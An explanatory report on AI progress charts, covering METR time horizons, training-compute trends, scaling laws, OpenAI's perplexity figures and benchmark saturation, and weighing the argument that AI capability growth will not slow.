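# AI progress charts and the argument that capability growth will not slow

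## The argument from progress charts

AI progress charts plot some measure of AI models against their release dates. The measure may be the amount of computation used to train a model, its score on a test, or the length of the tasks it can finish. On many of these charts, the points have stayed close to a rising line for years. Researchers, investors and officials extend the line to forecast what AI will be able to do next, a method statisticians call extrapolation.

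One widely read example is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who earlier worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind. Schrittwieser disputes the idea that AI progress had stalled. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, the post draws on several evaluations that show continued exponential improvement. It compares talk of an AI bubble to the early weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists lagged well behind what simple extrapolation had already made obvious. Schrittwieser argues that improvement has been consistent for years, so it would be very surprising if it suddenly stopped, and makes predictions for 2026 and 2027 on that basis.

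Schrittwieser puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break in the trend, without citing any law that forces progress to continue. This is partly fair, because a trend that has lasted through several generations of models probably has a persistent cause, even if nobody can say exactly what it is. The comparison with Covid is weaker. Epidemiologists knew that cases doubled because each infected person infected several others, and that the growth would end when the virus ran short of people to infect. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, an essay that defends the same style of argument, grants that the case for continued exponential growth is less robust for AI than it was for Covid, but finds no very strong argument for confidence in a plateau either.

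Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A measured quantity has followed a line for some years.
2. The quantity tracks capability, meaning what AI systems can do.
3. The line will continue for some further period.
4. So capability will reach a given level by a given date.

A reader can accept the trend line but doubt that it tracks anything important, or accept that it does but doubt that the trend will continue. The conclusion also requires a judgement about which height on the vertical axis corresponds to the capability level in question, and no chart contains that judgement.

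### Lines, axes and curves

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The trend line on a progress chart usually runs through only frontier models, those at or near the best measured performance when they were released. The most cited chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its vertical axis shows a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human, and a stricter version of the measure uses an 80% success rate.

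A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double at every stage. If it starts at Q₀ and has a doubling time d, its value after time t is Q₀ × 2^(t/d). The base-2 logarithm of that value is log₂ Q₀ + t/d, which plots against t as a straight line with slope 1/d. Chart-makers therefore like the logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples.

The table below shows three imaginary quantities that start at 1 and first double after six months. The exponential one keeps doubling every six months. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, has a ceiling of 64. Each doubling of the superexponential one takes a fifth less time than the last. The two height columns show how high the exponential quantity sits on a chart 12 centimetres tall, one with an ordinary axis from 0 to 64 and the other with a logarithmic axis from 1 to 64.

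| Months | Exponential | Height, ordinary axis | Height, logarithmic axis | Sigmoid | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 0 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.4 cm | 2 cm | 2.0 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.8 cm | 4 cm | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 8 | 1.5 cm | 6 cm | 7.2 | 17 |
| 24 | 16 | 3 cm | 8 cm | 13 | 148 |
| 30 | 32 | 6 cm | 10 cm | 22 | infinite |
| 36 | 64 | 12 cm | 12 cm | 32 | – |

On the ordinary axis, the first 18 months lie almost flat along the bottom, and the rise over the last six months takes up half the height of the sheet. If another six months are added and the chart is redrawn to fit, the same thing happens again, with the earlier rise squashed into the lower half. An exponential on an ordinary axis always seems to have taken off just recently, whatever date the chart ends on. The logarithmic axis removes this illusion because every doubling climbs the same 2 centimetres.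 Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls METR's chart remarkable because its points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which means that the length of task models can complete doubles over a fixed period, about seven months on METR's estimate.

The sigmoid column shows why a slowdown is hard to see in advance. The sigmoid is less than 5% below the exponential after one year, but only half its value after three. If the ceiling were 1,000 instead of 64, the sigmoid would be at about 60 after three years and the exponential at 64, a difference smaller than ordinary measurement error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this difficulty as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, to its own data. When only the early part of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce very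 different estimates of the ceiling.

A superexponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time. In the example, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.84, and the infinite series adds up to 30 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the curve must stop fitting before then. Forecasters who use such a curve are assuming that it will hold long enough to matter.

### Evidence on each step

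Much of the evidence on these steps came out after Schrittwieser's post. The evidence on whether the measured quantity has followed a line is fairly favorable to the argument. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in METR's human completion times, including uncertainty from failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The estimated horizons of individual models were less stable, and one plausible kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

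The points on these charts may not follow a single line. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward. The change seems to come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The newest points are also less reliable than the older ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is consistent with either a sharp acceleration or none.

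The link between the charted quantity and capability is less well supported. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed METR's estimates for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

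A progress chart also depends on which tasks it includes. METR published new measurements in November 2026 that included longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, although the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

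Figures from inside an AI company also show fast progress, but from a lower starting level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is still just short of 50%, while benchmark-based estimates of the task length at which agents succeed half the time were in the tens of hours at the time.

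The evidence on whether the trend will continue is mixed. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data on 15 frontier models and got an inflection point, where growth stops steepening, of 6 June 2025, which would mean the slowdown had already begun. Their data ended with a model from November 2025, and they acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either a sigmoid or an exponential. Nine months later, a METR team that had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reported an acceleration. Since October 2025, the company's combined benchmark score had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself.

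Inferring from a trend line when AI will reach a given level of capability is the least supported step in the argument, as some of the people who rely on it most admit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of this method. The first is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which can lead to vastly different predictions. The group has since started using other measures as well, such as how much AI speeds up engineers.

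### Weak and strong conclusions

A progress chart can support the modest conclusion that no slowdown will show in the next year or so, but fail to support a more ambitious one, such as a date by which AI will match or surpass human experts.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, describes a long-run doubling time of about 7 months and a faster one of about 3.5 months since 2024. Over one year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Progress is rapid either way, and a forecaster who picks the wrong rate is off by a factor of about three. Over five years, the factors are roughly 380 and 145,000, so the choice of rate matters far more for a five-year forecast than for a one-year forecast.

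The explainer keeps to the chart's own units. It projects that, if the trend continues, the time horizon will reach a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031, and it describes the meaning of longer time horizons as unclear. Other writers change the units. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a seven-month doubling time to mean that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, since six years contain a little over ten doublings. But METR's chart shows task length doubling, and nothing in the data shows that a model able to finish a task twice as long is twice as capable.

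METR's original study, from March 2025, predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take humans a month. Many readers took this narrower forecast as confirmation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI able to replace most workers, was five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that the study says little about AGI, "except to provide evidence against the most aggressive forecasts". *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend lines much beyond tasks of one working month, because past that point AI may be automating enough AI research to speed up progress, while limits on computing power could slow it around 2030.

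### Four views of the charts

People who look at these charts fall roughly into four camps. Some, like Schrittwieser, expect the trend to hold because it has held so far and nobody has shown what would end it. Others expect it to steepen as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's findings at Anthropic when they forecast that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A third camp expects the trend to flatten. Ge and colleagues attribute the recent gains to reasoning models and expect growth to fade unless new breakthroughs follow. The fourth camp thinks the charts cannot show which will happen. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace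 knowledge workers or endanger humanity, because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. The camps overlap somewhat, since Ge and colleagues also call continued exponential improvement plausible.

### Who acts on the charts

The dispute matters outside research because people with money and authority act on the charts. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in April 2026 that AI researchers and Wall Street investors are obsessed with the METR chart and study it for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest time horizon. Hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into chips and data centres in the hope, as Roose puts it, of keeping the line going up, and it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. Chief executives have changed strategy because AI might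 one day replace whole departments. Techno-optimists cite the chart as proof that AGI is close, while people worried about AI safety cite it as a sign of catastrophe.

Roose concludes that the chart measures none of these things. It covers programming and AI research, and does not show how many jobs AI could displace or how likely a disaster is. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Roose that the team had not expected such a straight line and that she was not sure how long it would continue. The trend also depends partly on investors' confidence in it. Greater computing power helps to push the points upward, and investors who expect the trend to continue help to pay for that computing power. If they lost confidence, some of that funding would disappear.

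By November 2026 the reaction had grown sharper. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The most influential new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying that publishing it could help competitors speed up their own research. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

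## Compute charts and the cost of continuing them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input rather than a measure of performance, but forecasters rely on it because more compute has usually improved performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that greater scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts compute trends among the forecasting inputs with real predictive signal, because they follow from the economics of hardware. Those economics also mean that someone has to pay for each further increase in compute.

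### Counting the operations

Developers often keep the figure to themselves, so chart-makers estimate it. If they know how big the model is, they can count. A language model is a large set of numbers called parameters, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. During training the model also makes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

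training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3 × 10²³ training operations, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

When a model's size is secret, chart-makers can sometimes estimate its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice, often about a third. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a third of that speed, the run comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, again in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

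In *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that made these charts popular, OpenAI used both methods and aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the two estimates differed by about 7%. Errors of this size hardly matter on a chart that spans many powers of ten. The choice of models matters more, as Epoch AI found when it compared several selections from one database. For each selection, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date and converted the slope into a yearly growth factor.

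| Models plotted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 months |
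| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |

A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has more than 1,000 citations or it set a record on a recognized benchmark. The 9.5× figure looks like the outlier, and Epoch AI thinks it reflects language models catching up with the rest of the field. They started small, grew quickly until they were as large as any other models, around mid-2020, and then slowed to the general pace. Extending the steeper line would have been a mistake, because the faster growth came from researchers choosing to scale up language models rather than from an increase in how fast they could scale models.

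### The 2018 line and its successors

OpenAI's 2018 chart had 15 points, running from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long this growth would last and that cost would eventually limit it, but that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

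Over the next few years, training compute grew more slowly than the 3.4-month doubling trend. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train. The table extends the 3.4-month trend from there and compares it with the models developers later trained. The last column starts from GPT-3 instead and uses the slower rates that Epoch AI later recommended.

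| Model | Released | Estimated operations | 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero | 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁵ | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁸ | 1–3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 4–8 × 10²⁵ |

By GPT-4, the 2018 line was more than 4,000 times too high. The slower rates are far more accurate, but the comparison is biased in their favor because Epoch AI fitted them to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have chosen a rate somewhere between 3× and 7× per year, which puts GPT-4 between 6 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That forecast would have been correct, but with a tenfold range less than three years ahead.

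Part of the trouble was that the 2018 chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of its compute simulating games to learn from, as few other systems did. An outlier at the end of a short series has a large effect on the slope. The earlier growth also had a cause that could not be repeated. According to OpenAI, most researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips until 2014, then moved to between 10 and 100 over the next two years. A laboratory with eight chips can find a hundred within a year or so, but one that already fills a data center has to build another. Epoch AI tentatively gives a similar explanation, that early experiments were small compared with the computing power available, while those above about 10²² operations required large dedicated clusters.

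The rate has been steadier since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The line has few recent points, however, because there is little data on closed models released after early 2025.

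The newest model is not always the largest. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. According to Transformer, matching the earlier jumps in compute between GPT generations would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A chart of only the largest training runs does not show such decreases.

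### Scaling laws

Developers pay for this growth because of a regularity known as a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources behind it. In its simplest form it is

L = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, C is training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can know exactly what a person will write next. The rest is the reducible error. A fuller version, the Chinchilla formula from DeepMind, replaces the compute term with one for the number of parameters and another for the number of tokens.

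If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible error by about 11% again. Halving the reducible error takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. If compute grows 5× a year, that takes between eight and nine years.

Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing inputs. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and adds one unit each year. With α at 0.05, the first addition doubles the total and cuts the reducible error by 3.4%, while the tenth raises the total by a tenth and cuts the error by only 0.5%. To keep the annual percentage cut constant, the developer has to multiply its compute by the same factor every year. At 4× a year, compute reaches 256 times its starting level after four years, and the reducible error falls by 24%. At 5× a year, compute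 reaches 625 times its starting level over the same period, and the error falls by 28%.

The formula predicts a model's error but not what the model can do at that error. A cut of a quarter, which looks small for a 625-fold increase, might be barely noticeable or might bring abilities that nobody expected.

### Money, chips, power and data

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the amortized cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, and finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of just over 5× a year, most of it from higher spending and the rest from better chips. Four more years of 3.5× annual growth would raise the cost of a frontier run 150-fold.

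In 2018 the largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy. OpenAI said absolute limits were far away because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware of all kinds. Spending is now much closer to those limits. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) projects that spending on AI chips and data centers alone will approach a trillion dollars in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies funding it.

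The leading developers can still grow faster than the industry for a while, because other companies use most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If two companies with a 20% share kept growing at that rate while the world's stock kept tripling, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry, so continuing to quadruple each year would mean more than doubling world spending annually. Even doubling would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

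More recent data supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the raw speed of a frontier training cluster grows about 3.55× a year, based on a comparison of GPT-4's chips with the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas. If both rates continued, the largest cluster's share of new chips would grow about 1.4× a year.

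The gap between 3.55× and 5× comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and 3.55 times 1.4 is about 5. But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Developers would then have to add chips faster or accept compute growth of about 3.6× a year.

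Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that chip manufacturing could support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training compute grows 5× a year from GPT-4's level, it will pass the low end of that range in mid-2028 and the central estimate in late 2029. On these numbers, manufacturing becomes a constraint around the end of the decade, though the estimate predates most of the present boom.

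Developers who want to keep up with the compute trend have to commit to data center sites long before they know what today's models will earn. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and in that time compute on the trend grows 25-fold. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the same growth rate would bring the total to 75 gigawatts in 2029, the output of about 75 large nuclear reactors.

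Meta's Hyperion data center should have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice as much as the largest data center now known. If Meta devoted all of it to a single nine-month training run at a third of top speed, the run would total about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. By the time it finished in autumn 2028, a trend line growing 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 9 × 10²⁸. Keeping up with that trend would take several such sites working together, or chips that compute faster by using less precise arithmetic.

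Epoch AI argued in 2025 that such waiting would by itself slow growth. Every tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and selling a product, and cautious investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next step. Epoch AI is more optimistic on its dashboard, where it describes the trends in compute and power as apparently set to continue through 2030. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless investors keep funding larger projects before they see returns.

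Data runs out more slowly, because developers usually enlarge the model and its training text together. Compute depends on the product of the two, so 625 times more compute needs only 25 times more text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030, and that images, audio and video might triple the usable supply. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 500 trillion words would be enough for a training run of about 10²⁹ operations. The 5× line from Grok 4 reaches that size around the end of 2028. Text would run out sooner because much of the web is too poor in quality to use, though developers can delay that by repeating text and generating new data.

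Growth would slow at these limits but not stop. Even if spending stayed flat, developers could keep adding to their stock of chips for years, each generation of chips would still improve on the last, and researchers could still find better methods. So Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, but it thinks the present rate of scaling cannot last unless the world economy changes fundamentally.

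### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to turn a slower compute line into a slower capability line. They write METR's 50% time horizon as

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a developer gets from each operation what two used to give. The algorithms themselves improve according to a standard equation from the economics of research:

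dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Algorithmic progress and larger training runs then both depend on the growth of compute.

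The last part of the model is the shape of F, the function that relates effective compute to time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and the compute used in research and training both followed nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes. Within the model, this can happen only if F is a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. The exponential growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

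Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well over about four powers of ten. It explained 91% of the variation left after giving each model family and benchmark its own starting level, and 95% after also correcting for inefficient mixes of model size and data. With unchanged algorithms, ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, and the test covered only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard it as decisive.

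Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. The forecast puts a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than under a straight extrapolation. Higher milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When they assumed diminishing returns to compute, a possibility raised by the flattening, even a one-week horizon was delayed by seven years instead of two.

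This result depends on the second equation, which includes compute but not researchers. The model therefore assumes that AI systems can't improve algorithms fast enough to make up for a shortage of chips. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth lowering time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year, and a company that can run thousands of AI researchers isn't limited to the people it can hire. Those AI researchers would also need chips, both to run on and for their experiments, so a shortage would still constrain them.

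The faster growth of time horizons since 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the model. For time horizons to double at twice the earlier pace, the model requires compute to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic axis, but Epoch AI's training-compute series contains no such jump. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Joel Becker, the third author, suspects part of the speed-up comes from the measurement, because the tasks METR can test increasingly resemble the tasks developers train on. A broader set of tasks might show slower growth, closer to what the model implies.

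Becker now doubts that the delays will matter much. In *Straight lines on graphs*, posted as joelbkr, he writes that capabilities are advancing so fast that remarkable milestones will probably arrive "before compute slowdowns have any time to bite". If the recent doubling time of 3.5 months holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours in October 2026 would pass a working month of 167 hours in the spring of 2027, well before OpenAI's projected slowdown. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon would reach that milestone at the end of 2027, just before the slowdown. The slowdown would still matter for horizons of a year or more.

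### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Most outsiders have had to guess at the quantity that scaling laws describe, because companies stopped publishing it for their best models. In late 2026 OpenAI released its own series in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of its base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. Log-perplexity, the L of the scaling law, is the average over all tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it keeps out of training.

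GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%. OpenAI links these modest steps to large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and the recent model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

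In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Benchmark scores and time horizons rose steeply in those years, so OpenAI's progress must have come mostly from what it did after pretraining. A chart of pretraining alone would have shown a plateau. The score then fell sharply in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

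Some of the curve's shape may be an artifact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a score per token depends on where the cuts fall. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve may reflect the measurement, but thezvi considers this unlikely. Other companies' models can be compared only if those companies use the same test. Microsoft used it, with OpenAI's permission and tokenizer, and reports a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

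It is also hard to estimate compute from these scores, because nobody knows the floor, L∞, for this text. With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times more effective compute if the floor were zero, and about 9,000 times more if it were 0.5. By comparison, compute growth of 5× a year from GPT-4's release to the autumn of 2026 comes to roughly 280-fold, before any improvement in algorithms.

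OpenAI acknowledges that the curve's floor is unknown. It expects the curve to flatten as models approach that floor, but it also expects each smaller gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence. If so, a slowdown on this chart would not be evidence that capability growth is slowing. The company wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. It expects further transformative capabilities when scores reach 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

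## Benchmark scores, saturation and combined indexes

Unlike compute and perplexity, benchmark scores measure what a model can do. But most benchmarks give the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Because that percentage cannot exceed 100, its line on a chart has to flatten however fast AI improves.

### Steady progress on a percentage scale

Testing experts often relate ability to score with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here x is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty, measured in logits. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Suppose models start three logits below a benchmark's difficulty and gain one logit every year.

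| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

The scores alone look like a slow start, a takeoff around year 3 and then a plateau, although ability rose at the same rate throughout. A change in how fast scores rise therefore does not necessarily show that progress sped up or slowed down. The last year looks like the weakest since the start, yet the error rate fell by 60%, from 12% to 5%. In the steep year before the 73% score, it fell by only 46%, from 50% to 27%.

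The chart doesn't rule out a slowdown either. If ability had risen by only half a logit in the last year, the score would have been 92% instead of 95%. On a benchmark with 200 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.4 points, so chance could easily produce a 3-point gap.

### The life of a benchmark

MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, is saturated, meaning that frontier models have scored so close to its practical limit that the differences between them could be noise. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. In the scores Lee gives, GPT-2 got 32.4% when researchers published the test in 2020, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 led with 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting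 MMLU scores.

The last two gains on MMLU were 2.3 points and then 1.5, but whether this is a slowdown depends on the benchmark's ceiling. If the usable range runs from 25% to 93%, the gains are 0.47 and 0.45 logits, which is steady progress. If the ceiling is 100%, the second gain in logits is about 25% smaller than the first, and if it is 91%, the second is almost 50% larger. Nobody knows the true ceiling to within two points, so MMLU scores cannot show whether progress over those years slowed, held steady or sped up.

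Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in early 2025. The best model at the time scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the top score was 44.7%, and in June Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, rose much faster. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Fable 5 reached 88%. The rise reflects both progress in the field and Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Fable 5 was also tested on a second version of the tier, which may explain some of the jump.

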